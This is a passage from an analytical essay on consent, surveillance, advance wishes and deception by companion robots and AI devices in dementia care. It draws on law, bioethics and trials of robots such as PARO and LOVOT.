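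Independent review could make up for some of this ignorance, but often no such review takes place. *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia* (Dinesen, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at three Danish nursing homes with specialised dementia units. LOVOT is a Japanese companion robot, 43 centimetres tall, that rolls on three wheels and responds to touch. It has a heat-sensing camera on its head and can photograph and recognise faces, but it is not a language-model agent. Of the 42 residents, 12 spent 20 to 30 minutes alone with the robot and a member of staff about twice a week for four weeks. The other 30 met two robots in small groups twice a week for 12 weeks.

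The robots made no clinically significant difference to the residents' well-being. Residents' expressions tended to be more positive after sessions than before, but the staff who helped run the trial scored them, and there was no comparison group. In interviews, staff described a woman who cried with happiness when she held the robot. They also described a man who reacted violently after being with it, and staff quickly took him away.

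Some residents signed their own consent forms, but for most of them a spouse, daughter or son signed as guardian. This is odd, because the study's inclusion criterion was mild dementia, and many people with mild dementia can decide whether to spend half an hour with a robot. Either many of the residents had more advanced dementia than the criterion suggests, or relatives signed for people who could have decided for themselves. It is unclear which, because the account of recruitment does not mention any assessment of capacity.

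The researchers had asked the regional ethics committee whether the trial needed its approval. It did not, because LOVOT was not a medical device and the trial involved no new treatment. The team still held meetings where residents, relatives and staff could ask questions, excluded anyone who refused, and kept the robots off the internet so that no data would reach the maker's server in Japan. These precautions were sensible, but nobody outside the project had to approve them, and a less careful team could have left the robots connected. A family that buys a companion for a parent is not doing research, so it has no ethics committee to consult.

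### Other people in the room

Paul's authority covers only his father. If Leonard shared a room, a camera over his bed might also film his roommate getting dressed, so the roommate or his own surrogate would need to consent. The camera would also film visitors and the night worker who lifts Leonard off the floor, and she may worry that her employer will use the pictures to judge her work.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Guidance on the Use of CCTV in Residential Care Settings* (2026), which covers nursing homes, treats consent as a generally unsuitable legal basis for filming, because people who depend on a home for their care may be unable to refuse without consequences. The home has to find another legal basis and show that it has a real and specific problem that less intrusive measures cannot reasonably solve. Even if Paul and every other family on the corridor sign, the home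 has not yet shown that it may film. The commission sets an extremely high threshold for cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms, and in almost every case it expects a formal assessment of the risks to the people affected. It also tells homes to check separately whether they may film employees, and not to use cameras as a substitute for staff.

The guidance leaves a gap that matters for Leonard, because the commission takes the view that a camera that shows a live picture without storing it falls outside data protection law. The commission recommends training and limits on who can watch, but a live feed from a bedroom exposes a man's body just as much as a recording does. Using software to analyse the picture for falls may well count as processing personal data, in which case the law would apply.

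Under a separate code from Ireland's Mental Health Commission, from 2027 services will have to declare any cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms and give their reasons, according to *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used* (Michael, 2026). They must also review all the monitoring technology they already use. The code covers mental health services, so ordinary nursing homes do not have to make this declaration. The same disclosure from nursing homes would help surrogates, since a daughter choosing a home could see which ones film their residents and why.

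### When monitoring amounts to detention

In England and Wales, a surrogate such as an attorney or deputy cannot authorise a deprivation of liberty, meaning confinement to which Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies. The local authority must approve it in a care home or hospital, under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, and a court must approve it anywhere else. Constant monitoring therefore needs review by someone outside the family and the home only if it counts as a deprivation of liberty.

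From 2014, many people with dementia counted as deprived of their liberty under the "acid test" that the Supreme Court adopted in a case known as Cheshire West. Under this test, a person was confined if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. Lawyers also understood the case to mean that someone who lacked the capacity to decide where to live could not validly consent to being confined there. A resident of a locked dementia unit with sensors on her bed and door would normally have met the test, however contented she was.

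On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. All seven judges agreed that no single factor is decisive. A court must look at the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how carers apply them, and it may consider how normal the setting is, what the restrictions are for and whether the person objects. The judges also held that a person who lacks capacity to choose her living arrangements can still give "valid consent" to confinement if she is aware enough of her situation to know and communicate whether she is happy with it. If there is serious doubt about this, nobody should infer consent.

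Valid consent in this sense is closer to assent than to ordinary consent. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* quotes a passage in which the judges distinguish this kind of consent from consent to waive a right. If Irene smiles when staff ask whether she likes living in the care home, that may help show that she is not detained there, but it does not mean that she has agreed to a microphone in her room.

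Article 5 protects physical liberty, so being watched does not alone amount to confinement. A camera that summons help after Leonard falls hardly restricts his movements, but a door sensor does if it brings a worker to turn him back whenever he heads for the garden. The turning back is what matters legally. The judges accepted that electronic monitoring can be overused, misused or abused, and that even a domestic setting can involve a deprivation of liberty.

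A resident's objection now carries much more weight, but monitoring could make it harder to see. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists attempts to leave and pushing staff away as signs of objection. Under it, staff should refer a case if they are in doubt or if the person seems content only some of the time. But if a sensor alerts a worker as soon as a resident gets up, the worker can meet her in the corridor with a cup of tea. The resident then never reaches the door, and nobody records that she tried to leave. A log of the sensor's alerts would be useful evidence if an assessor asked for it.

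Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) describes the case of AR, a 25-year-old man with a learning disability and autism who lives under close supervision. Judge Burrows warned that highly restrictive regimes may not look like detention when the setting is homely and has no bars on the windows. He nevertheless decided that AR was not confined, partly because AR would need supervision wherever he lived. Many people with advanced dementia could also need supervision wherever they live.

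The government expects the ruling to reduce the number of authorisations significantly. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The ruling's benefits are that it gives weight to how people without capacity feel about where they live and spares contented residents a procedure designed for detention. The drawback is that fewer outsiders will now come into the building, since the procedure also brought them in.

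People who are not deprived of their liberty still have the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the Convention. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports a case about disabled twin sisters in which a barrister argued that this right requires an independent check, because the local authority both imposes the restrictions and judges whether they are proportionate. Judge Burrows rejected the argument that the check had to come from outside the state. He relied on existing duties to review care plans and provide advocates, and noted that an appeal court had emphasised advocates for people who have no suitable relative. This leaves a gap for residents who do have one, because a relative such as Irene's daughter is a poor check on whether Irene should have the microphone if she wants it herself.

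### Asking an AI system what the person would want

If relatives predict preferences badly, software might do better. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) explored predicting a patient's choice from what similar people say they want. One simple rule assumed that people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It predicted patients' choices about as well as surrogates did.

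In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version, the personalised patient preference predictor, in the American Journal of Bioethics. Developers would train a language model on material from one person's life, such as her emails, social media posts, medical records and past decisions. If she lost capacity, her surrogate or doctor could use the model to predict what she would choose. Part of the proposal's appeal is that it might relieve families of some of the burden. Its co-authors include Wendler and Rid, whose review found such distress among surrogates.

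Some evidence suggests that a model can learn an individual's opinions. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model that answered survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Because people's own answers varied, nobody could have predicted them perfectly. Language models have improved a great deal since. But the participants had capacity and were answering a general social survey, not deciding whether to live with a camera.

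Critics object that a prediction can be accurate without respecting the person's autonomy. A statistical rule could correctly predict that Leonard dislikes cameras, based on the fact that most 83-year-old piano tuners do, and still take no account of his reasons. Earp and colleagues can reply that their personalized predictor learns from the person's own words. That reply is fair if the model can cite the letter in which Leonard wrote about his sister's care home, since Paul can then read it and judge. It is much less convincing if the model gives only a probability.

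Checking the prediction is harder. Researchers can test a predictor on people who still have capacity, but Leonard can no longer confirm whether it predicted his wishes correctly. Dementia may also have changed what he wants, and a model trained on his old letters would miss that. If Paul is tired and unsure, he may accept the answer without much scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias. It would be safer for him to write down his own view and his reasons before he sees the prediction, so that he rechecks the evidence if the two disagree.

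The predictor also needs a record of the person's opinions, which private people are least likely to provide. Leonard wrote few emails and posted nothing online, so his family would have to give his letters to a company to find out whether he would mind a camera. He would have had to consent to that while he still could. Irene has talked to her companion every day for years, so its maker has the most detailed record of her opinions. If her daughter wants to know whether Irene would keep the device, the company best placed to build the predictor also makes money from her subscription.

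## Present refusals and earlier wishes

Irene can unplug the companion every Monday after her daughter plugs it back in over the weekend. Even if the daughter has full authority as Irene's surrogate, someone still has to decide how much weight to give the unplugging, and whether it outweighs what Irene said about the device three years earlier.

### Agreeing, going along and refusing

Assent and dissent are agreement and refusal, in words or behaviour, by someone who lacks the capacity to give valid consent. The guide *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* sets a fairly strict standard for assent. The person must understand at least some of what is involved and be able to communicate a choice, and a surrogate must still consent. The Swedish study *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* uses a looser definition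 that also accepts a nonverbal sign of willingness to cooperate. *A New Strategy for Animal Research*, which describes the human categories before turning to animals, notes that there is no general agreement on how much understanding assent requires. It treats acquiescence, or merely going along, as a separate category.

Irene assents if she strokes the robot cat and says "leave him here", and dissents if she pushes it off her lap. If she goes on drinking her tea while a technician screws a radar unit to the wall, she has done neither, and she may not know that the unit is there. Requiring assent would keep most devices away from people with severe dementia, including some that would help them, but requiring only the absence of dissent would allow almost any unobtrusive device.

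### A veto for the resident

SafelyYou, a San Francisco company, makes a camera system that detects falls and alerts staff. Bayen, Nickels and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection*, tested it with residents who had severe cognitive impairment in six Californian homes for people with dementia. The team explained the study to each resident and gave her legal representative, usually the next of kin, spoken and written information and a consent form. If the resident gave any sign, verbal or nonverbal, that she did not want a camera in her bedroom, the team left her out, whatever her representative thought. The cameras recorded no sound and were placed high in a corner where residents could see them, never in the bathroom. A notice on the bedroom door reminded everyone of the filming, and the resident could decline at any time.

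Of the 193 residents, 66 took part. The results do not separate residents who objected from those whose relatives refused, so they do not show how often anyone used the veto. Bayen and colleagues call the resident's right to decline "assent", but by the stricter definition it is only the absence of dissent. A resident who looked out of the window during the explanation, without objecting, could have ended up with a camera. To object later, a resident must also notice the camera. She has few occasions to do so because it is silent and near the ceiling, and if she has severe dementia, she may not understand the sign on her door.

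Minnesota has written a similar veto into law. Under *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities*, section 144.6502 of the Minnesota Statutes, a resident of a nursing home or assisted living facility must normally consent in writing before anyone puts a camera or listening device in her room. A representative may consent for her only if a medical professional finds that she currently cannot understand and appreciate what the monitoring involves, and only if she has not "affirmatively objected" orally, visually or with a communication aid. The Minnesota Department of Health tells representatives on its official form that in most circumstances they may not consent for a resident.

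The representative has to ask the resident first. He must explain what kind of device it is, who may see the recordings, and that she can refuse all recording or set conditions, such as switching the device off while she dresses or bathes, or while an intimate partner visits. The consent form then gives the date of the conversation, the names of those present and an acknowledgement that she did not object.

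This is a stronger protection than most residents elsewhere have, but it depends heavily on the representative's honesty. The son who wants the camera also explains it to his mother and certifies that she did not object, and the law does not require an independent witness. The law is also clearer about objections before installation than after. Minnesota Statutes allow the resident, or the representative who consented for her, to withdraw consent, and they protect a worker who switches the camera off at the resident's direction. They do not specify what happens if a resident without capacity objects in the third month and her son wants to keep the camera on.

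The law is also limited to devices that residents or their representatives install at their own expense, and it does not affect electronic monitoring of health care that other laws allow. It may therefore not cover a provider that fits fall-detection cameras along a corridor, and it does not cover a radar unit that captures neither sound nor video.

### Reading a refusal

People with severe dementia refuse mostly through their behavior. Someone may turn her face to the wall when the companion speaks, hang a cardigan over its screen, pull at the cable, or become agitated at the same time every evening. *A Tale of Two Capacities* reviews research guidelines under which investigators should treat physical signs of distress like these as dissent and respect it. The Canadian guidelines list anxiety, depression, embarrassment and acute stress. Any such list for bedroom cameras should include embarrassment,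 although it is easy to miss in someone who has stopped talking.

Even a carer standing next to the person can misjudge whether they are willing to receive care. *Nurturing Attentiveness*, an observation study of personal care in advanced dementia, describes a family carer trying to brush someone's teeth. The person said "be quickly then" and asked for the toothbrush, but also let go of it twice and twice said "I don't want to". The carer began brushing. The person shouted "don't do it" and, after two minutes of unease, walked out with their teeth unbrushed. Such encounters were uncommon, but the researchers saw the same features in care homes, where carers sometimes continued without a clear signal to do so.

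Agitation can also be unrelated to the device. *Could negative behaviors by patients with dementia be positive communication?* recounts the case of an 82-year-old man with late-stage Alzheimer's who cracked two ribs against a bathroom sink. He could not describe his pain, and nobody diagnosed the injury straight away. If a man like him hits out whenever his companion robot starts talking, he may hate the robot, or he may be in pain and unable to bear any noise. If pain is the cause, removing the robot without investigating further would leave his injury untreated.

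The researchers in the Swedish study wanted to film carers helping people with dementia to move, for example from bed to chair. They consulted the next of kin, the responsible nurse and the carers who worked closest to the person. They also asked the person again close to each filming and allowed time for an answer. If they were unsure what someone was expressing, or if the person seemed displeased, they left that person out. This rule is workable in research because being left out of a study does people little harm.

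At home, there may be no one to notice a refusal. When Irene unplugs the companion, her daughter's phone is likely to show only that the device is offline, and people respond to an offline device by plugging it in again. If Irene covers the lens with a cardigan, it looks like a blocked camera. Developers could easily label such events as possible refusals and show relatives how often they happen. A daughter who learned that her mother had unplugged the device on eleven evenings in a month would have reason to consider whether her mother wants it.

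### Whether an agent could detect refusal

Today's language models have little trouble recognising "stop" or "go away" in many languages and phrasings, but they still sometimes miss a refusal or detect one that wasn't made. The clinic agent that Breithaupt and colleagues tested, which ran on an older model, ended some interviews because it wrongly identified a request to stop. That mistake is minor, since a patient who wants to continue can say so. Missing a real refusal is more serious, and in severe dementia the most important refusals are nonverbal.

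An agent needs a camera to see someone turn away. A companion that watched Irene's face for signs that she disliked being watched would add to the intrusion it was meant to limit. It also would not detect acquiescence, because a resident who has given up objecting may look content. Developers would struggle to test such a detector, because they would have to compare its output with the judgement of people who know the resident, and the toothbrushing case shows how uncertain that judgement can be.

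Refusals are also hard to report reliably when they are rare. Suppose a companion speaks to Irene 40 times a day and she refuses twice. A detector that caught 90% of refusals and wrongly flagged 5% of the other moments would average 1.8 correct flags a day and 1.9 false ones, so about half of its reports would be wrong. If every report went to Irene's daughter, she would soon stop reading them.

When the agent is unsure whether Irene has refused, what it should do depends on how much harm stopping could cause. If it was about to suggest a game, it should go quiet, since a needless silence would do her very little harm. It should not ask "Are you sure?" several times, because repeated questions wear down a refusal. If it was reminding her to take her heart tablets, it should stop talking and tell a named person that she may have refused, so that someone can ring her or visit. A fall detector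 is a harder case, because switching it off at every ambiguous gesture could leave her on the floor all night. But a person who has seen her should then promptly decide whether it stays on, rather than leaving the software to guess that she didn't mean to refuse.

### Dworkin, Dresser and the case of Margo

These rules all concern what a person refuses now, but Leonard, the private man with the falls, rejected cameras years ago and would probably not notice one today. Philosophers have argued for decades, mostly about life-saving treatment, over whether a person's earlier wishes or present attitude should count.

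The standard example is based on a real woman, Margo, whom the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) describes how Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in a seemingly random order, and did not appear to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while competent, had signed an advance directive, a document with instructions for her future care, refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) considers whether doctors should withhold antibiotics if she catches a pneumonia they would easily cure.

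Dworkin argues that respect for Margo requires following the directive. His argument builds on an earlier paper, *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), which rejects the idea that we respect people's choices because they usually know what is good for them. We also let people smoke who wish they didn't, and we let a patient give up treatment so that someone else can have it. On his "integrity view", autonomy protects a person's capacity to shape a whole life around her own character and convictions. Someone with serious dementia has lost that capacity, so respect for her autonomy no longer requires following her present choices. It still requires following the choices she made while she had the capacity, which Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

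Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, doctors should give him the blood, because his plea is a new exercise of autonomy. Suppose instead that an accident has deranged him, and that he will recover and be appalled to have received the blood. Dworkin thinks a transfusion would then violate his autonomy, even though he is demanding it. In Dworkin's view, an earlier decision is canceled only when someone still in charge of his life changes his mind, which a person with serious dementia can no longer do. Dworkin admits that this has austere consequences. He says we may be unable to refuse someone who pleads to live, but giving way would override that person's autonomy.

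Dworkin's second argument is based on Margo's own good. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life go well as a whole. He thinks Margo still has critical interests but can no longer form an opinion about them, so her directive remains the best statement of what is good for her. On this account, substituted judgement and best interests lead to the same decision.

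Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, argued in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) adds evidence from psychology that people often overestimate how badly illness or injury will affect their well-being, and that many who become disabled adapt better than they expected. Someone who writes a directive at 60 may be trying to avoid misery she will never experience. By the time it applies, she may also have forgotten the values behind it, and her words and behaviour may express different ones. Dresser would have families and doctors examine how each option would affect the patient now, and reject those that would cause pain or distress.

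The best-known reply to Dworkin comes from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who points out that his notion of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains, a person with Alzheimer's can lose the second ability while keeping the first. A woman in the middle stages may care deeply about her family and yet be too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks that caring in this way is enough to give her present wishes authority, and that a surrogate's job is to help her carry them out. Carter suggests Dworkin could answer that values that appear after the brain has changed may not truly be the person's own, just as we would not hold someone to convictions he expressed on a hallucinogenic drug. But the drug user can disown what he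 said once the drug wears off, whereas Margo will never recover and be able to disown her paintings.

Dworkin's account offers a reply to Dresser's view. Evidence that people mispredict their happiness undermines only directives that rest on such predictions. A woman might write, "I expect I'll be perfectly cheerful, and I still don't want my life to end like that." Studies of adaptation don't count against her directive, because she already expects to be happy. If carers may set the directive aside because she now seems content, she never had the control over the end of her life that it seemed to offer.

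### "Even if I tell you to stop"

Suppose Irene, in the first year, tells her companion, "Keep reminding me about my tablets even if I tell you to stop." Like the Jehovah's Witness, she is trying to bind her later self. Her instruction is also an actual decision about the situation she later finds herself in. Dworkin requires such a decision and does not accept a family's guess about what would have suited the person's character.

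On Dworkin's view, while Irene can still run her own life, "stop" is a change of mind and the agent should obey it. Once she has lost that general capacity, "stop" no longer cancels her earlier instruction and the reminders should continue. The agent would therefore have to judge how impaired she is and obey her least when she is most impaired. That judgment concerns her standing as a person, and a tabletop device should not make it. Dworkin's test also differs from the one in English law, which asks whether she can make this particular decision now. On a good morning, Irene might pass the legal test and fail Dworkin's.

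Under Dresser's view, the agent need not always obey "stop". Margo's earlier wish threatens her life and her present contentment is a reason to treat her, whereas Irene's earlier wish protects her health and her present refusal of the tablets may harm it. A follower of Dresser would ask how the reminders affect Irene today. If she grumbles and then takes the tablet, the reminders should probably continue. If the voice frightens her every evening and the tablet brings only a small benefit, they should stop. Even then, Dworkin would see her autonomy as a reason to continue, though pity might outweigh it.

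An instruction closer to Margo's would be "Switch yourself off for good once I can't follow the news." If Irene later can't follow the news but loves the morning jokes, Dworkin favours switching the device off and Dresser favours leaving it on. Dresser seems right about the jokes. Little of Irene's life as a whole depends on whether she enjoys a device's jokes in her eighties, so the integrity argument is much weaker here than in a decision about dying. It is stronger when the earlier wish was about who may see her naked.

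The reminder instruction also leaves open how many times the agent may repeat the reminder, whether it may call the daughter, and what happens when the doctor changes the prescription. A careful agent would read the instruction narrowly, as permission to try once or twice more in the same tone and then hand the matter to a person.

### What the law of agency assumes

In agency law, an ordinary agent loses authority when the principal, the person who granted it, loses capacity. One justification for this rule is that a principal who can't follow what her agent is doing can't correct or dismiss him. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* softens the rule by ending the authority only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found it. An agent under a durable power of attorney, which survives the principal's incapacity, owes her duties in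 exchange, such as acting in good faith and within the powers she gave, and a court can review what he does.

Both rules assume an agent who can receive notice, owe loyalty and answer to a court. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, and in England an attorney for health and welfare must be an adult human being. Irene's companion is therefore not her agent in law, even if its maker calls it one. If the ordinary rule applied, the reminders would lapse just when she began to need them; the durable rule would let them continue, but under an "attorney" that nobody could hold to its duties. In practice, her instruction is a product setting that stays in effect until somebody changes it or the company drops the feature.

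Irene would do better to address the instruction to a person. She could appoint an attorney and write down what she wants the device to do and when the attorney should overrule it. In England, the Mental Capacity Act requires anyone deciding in her best interests to consider a relevant written statement that she made while she had capacity. The statement would not bind them, because the Act makes only advance refusals of treatment binding. A bedroom camera is probably not treatment, so Paul would have to consider even a signed refusal from Leonard but would not be bound by it.

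### Planning for technology in advance

Few people have written anything of the kind. Let's Talk Tech, the web application for people with mild Alzheimer's, is meant to change that. Clara Berridge's team at the University of Washington modelled it on tools for planning medical care. The team first asked experts which technologies most needed discussing and how to reduce their risks. It then asked 825 people which safeguards mattered to them, including 201 who had memory problems or had seen a doctor about their memory. The application summarises the person's wishes about each technology, including any conditions, and the pair can reopen and edit the summary.

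*Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2023) compared the pilot pairs' answers before and after use. It found medium to large improvements in relatives' knowledge of the person's preferences, which a surrogate needs for substituted judgement, and in how prepared relatives felt to decide. But the second survey came on average only 16 days after the first. Nobody yet knows whether a man who learns that his wife would refuse a camera will remember it years later, when he may have to decide for her.

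The pilot is also relevant to Dresser's doubts about prediction. Some participants with dementia felt no need for the technologies yet and found it hard to say what they would want. Members of 12 pairs asked for more scenarios about the future. Berridge and colleagues recognize that this request is difficult to meet, because people in general are poor at imagining their future selves and Alzheimer's makes abstract thinking harder. One wife, whose husband had reached the middle stages, thought he would have answered with better judgement and more consideration for her earlier on. He now worried more about a camera judging him. She took this as a reason to trust his answers less, but his worry is also a good reason not to install a camera.

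A plan is useful only if the people making decisions can find it. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, asked 15 further pairs and 32 clinicians about sharing a summary of the patient's preferences. Ten of the relatives wanted to share it with family and eight with clinicians. Thirty of the clinicians wanted to receive it, 25 of them through the patient's electronic record. The clinicians came from clinics attached to Alzheimer's research centres, so family doctors may be less keen.

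The randomised trial should provide better evidence. Pairs who use the application and pairs who receive usual care answer surveys at two weeks and three months, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use*. The main outcomes are how prepared relatives feel and how conflicted they are about decisions. The trial also measures whether relatives intend to honour the person's preferences. MediFind's *Mechanistic Study of the Let's Talk Tech Dyadic Behavioral Intervention* lists a February 2025 start and an estimated April 2026 completion, but the results do not appear to be out yet. Three months is also too short for many people to lose capacity and begin to refuse what they once accepted.

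Any such plan should include a question about that reversal, such as "If you agree to this now and later keep unplugging it, what should your daughter do?" Irene could have answered it in the first year, when she chose the companion.

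## Deception by companion machines

By evening Irene often mistakes her companion device's voice for her dead sister's. The device has never claimed to be her sister, and nobody in the family has suggested that it is. She has a false belief, but it is not obvious that anyone has deceived her.

### What counts as deception

To deceive someone, in the ordinary sense, is to intentionally lead them to believe something false, whether through words, silence, or an object such as a wax apple in a fruit bowl. Pretence is different because everyone involved knows what is going on, as when a grandmother sips from a child's empty teacup. Anthropomorphism, the habit of treating things as if they had human traits, may or may not involve a false belief, since people who swear at a printer seldom think it can hear them. Honest errors can also cause false beliefs without deception, as when a companion machine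 repeats a weather service's mistaken forecast of sunshine.

The ordinary definition of deception is hard to apply to robots because the maker of a robot seal may want people to feel that it enjoys their company without wanting them to believe it. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) collects several definitions that rely less on intention. For Andreas Matthias, a robot deceives when it suggests a mental or emotional capacity that it does not have. Amanda and Noel Sharkey hold that creating an illusion of mental states is deceptive in itself, because robots have no thoughts or experiences. For Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, however, a robot deceives only if its design leads people to believe that it is a real human or animal. Mark Coeckelbergh compares deception by robots to a magic show, in which the performer, audience and setting together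 create the illusion.

John Danaher writes that a robot deceives when its representations or signals create a misleading impression. The impression may concern the outside world, a capacity that the robot only seems to have, or a capacity that it has and conceals. Danaher worries most about concealment, which he calls betrayal. He worries less about robots that act fond of people, because he thinks consistent outward behaviour is our only evidence of fondness, even in other people.

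PARO, the robot seal, turns towards a voice and coos when someone strokes it, which suggests pleasure. Matthias and the Sharkeys would have to call this deceptive even when the person holding the seal is the engineer who services it, which is too broad. Sorell and Draper's test is too narrow. In a Canadian hospital study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, a worker explained to a patient called Max that PARO was a robot with sensors in its whiskers. Max still concluded from its gaze and movements that it liked him. If he meant it, he was wrong about what mattered most to him, even though he may never have believed PARO was a live seal.

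A talking lamp that says it is a robot easily passes Sorell and Draper's test, but it could still fail Danaher's by saying "I missed you". Telling Irene in the morning that it is a robot also does little to help her in the evening, when much depends on the people around her. If she tells her daughter that her sister rang, and the daughter replies "How lovely, what did she say?", the daughter becomes partly responsible for the false belief. Coeckelbergh's account handles this case better than the others.

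A cloned voice can come to deceive someone who once knew it was artificial, even if the machine hasn't changed. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* that Amazon has demonstrated a feature that recreates voices, including those of dead people, from audio clips. Suppose a widow named Ruth asks for a companion with her late husband's voice. While she knows what it is, it is something like a recording that can reply. Three years later, with moderate dementia, she may believe that he is on the telephone and wonder why he never comes home.

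Several of the definitions do not cover the plainest kind of lie. A robot that tells an 85-year-old woman "your mother is coming tomorrow" claims no feelings and does not need to pass for human, so neither Matthias's criterion nor Sorell and Draper's applies. Danaher's definition does apply, because the robot has misrepresented the world. It also covers the companion that scores Irene's memory while appearing only to chat. His definition is the most useful for care, provided that it is applied to the actual user at the time and that what carers say about the robot counts as part of the signal.

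### What people with dementia believe about robots

Wang and colleagues searched ten years of research for studies that described how people with dementia responded to companion robots. They found 26 studies, with 558 participants and 21 robots. Most of the robots looked like animals, and only six could speak.

The studies contain many signs that people attributed life and feelings to the robots. One resident suggested that a robot was "sick" when somebody had switched it off. Others asked about feeding a robotic cat or letting it out. When a baby-like robot cried, a woman with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. Some people became distressed because they thought a meowing robotic cat wanted something they could not provide.

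How people behave towards a companion robot is weak evidence of what they believe about it. One person felt sorry for a robotic cat because it had two broken legs, then added, "Good job it's not real!" Another sang to PARO, a robotic seal, and told it "I love you", but also pointed out where its batteries were. A participant in a Swedish study took a robotic cat for a machine on some days and for a living animal on others. Most of these reports come from staff and researchers, who had to guess what the person thought.

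The review could not establish which features of a robot deceive people. Purring, fur and movement usually occur together, so separating their effects would take experiments that change one feature at a time and then check what people believe. Wang and colleagues propose that a quick, intuitive impression of life becomes a false belief when slower reasoning fails to correct it. They argue that willingly suspending disbelief, as theatre audiences do, is harmless, and that the ethical problem begins when a person does not know she is doing it. This distinction is sensible, but a carer will often be unable to tell which is happening.

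Few of the robots in the review spoke, so it probably understates what a language-model companion can do. A purring robot cat gives Irene some reason to think it is alive, but she has much better reason to think somebody is there when a voice remembers her sister's name and asks a sensible follow-up question.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case against such machines in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), when the robots in question were toys such as Sony's AIBO. In outline it has three premises:

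1. To benefit significantly from a robot companion, a person must be mistaken about what the relationship really is.
2. A false belief of this kind is bad for the person, even if it is pleasant.
3. People who design, sell or hand out robots in order to produce the belief are responsible for it.

If all three are true, it is wrong to make or provide the robots to the extent that doing so encourages the delusion.

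#### Whether the benefit needs the illusion

One objection is that people enjoy novels and dolls without being mistaken about them. If a robot seal comforts people in the same way, or because it is soft, its benefit doesn't depend on a false belief.

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the trial that comes closest to testing this. The researchers recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In nine homes, 138 residents received PARO, a robotic seal. In ten others, 140 residents received the same seal with its robotic features disabled. In the remaining nine, 137 residents continued their usual care. Residents in the two seal groups each had a seal to themselves for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks, and nobody encouraged them to play with it. Trained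 researchers coded films of each resident before and during the sessions.

After ten weeks, residents looked at the working PARO seal more than at the inactive one, by 0.61 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. They also talked to it slightly more (0.29). The two seals did not differ significantly in their effects on pleasure, agitation or any other measured mood. Compared with usual care, PARO produced a small increase in pleasure (0.20) and a very small reduction in agitation seen on film (0.12). Staff questionnaires showed no difference in agitation between any of the groups. In the first week, residents showed more pleasure with PARO than with the inactive seal, but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant, which suggests that novelty played a part.

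This result is weaker evidence against Sparrow than it looks. If the benefit came from taking the seal for a living thing, disabling it should have removed most of the benefit, but a non-significant difference does not show that the two seals were equally good. On the trial's measure of pleasure, PARO scored 1.12 points higher than usual care and 0.79 points higher than the disabled seal (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 1.74). The robotic features may therefore account for all of PARO's small advantage over usual care or for none of it. The trial also did not measure whether residents believed the seal was alive. Most were severely impaired, and some may have taken the inactive seal for a sleeping animal. Others may have enjoyed the working one as they would a music box.

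Later research has not settled the matter. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, reviewed 15 reports of randomised trials with 705 participants. Robots reduced agitation by 0.36 standard deviations, and anxiety fell in the two studies that measured it. The robots had no significant effect on depression or quality of life. The comparison groups received standard care, so the benefit could have come from the illusion, a soft object or something new to do. An older review, *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents*, mentions a pilot that compared a robotic cat with a plush one and found no significant effect on agitation.

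Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, tested the effect of how often residents used PARO, a robotic seal. In six Japanese group homes, 85 residents could play with it for an hour either once or three times a week for a month. Care workers' reported burden fell more in the homes with three weekly sessions, but the difference in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant. The pandemic cut the trial short and left it with too few participants. The trial also had no comparison group with an inactive seal or with no seal at all.

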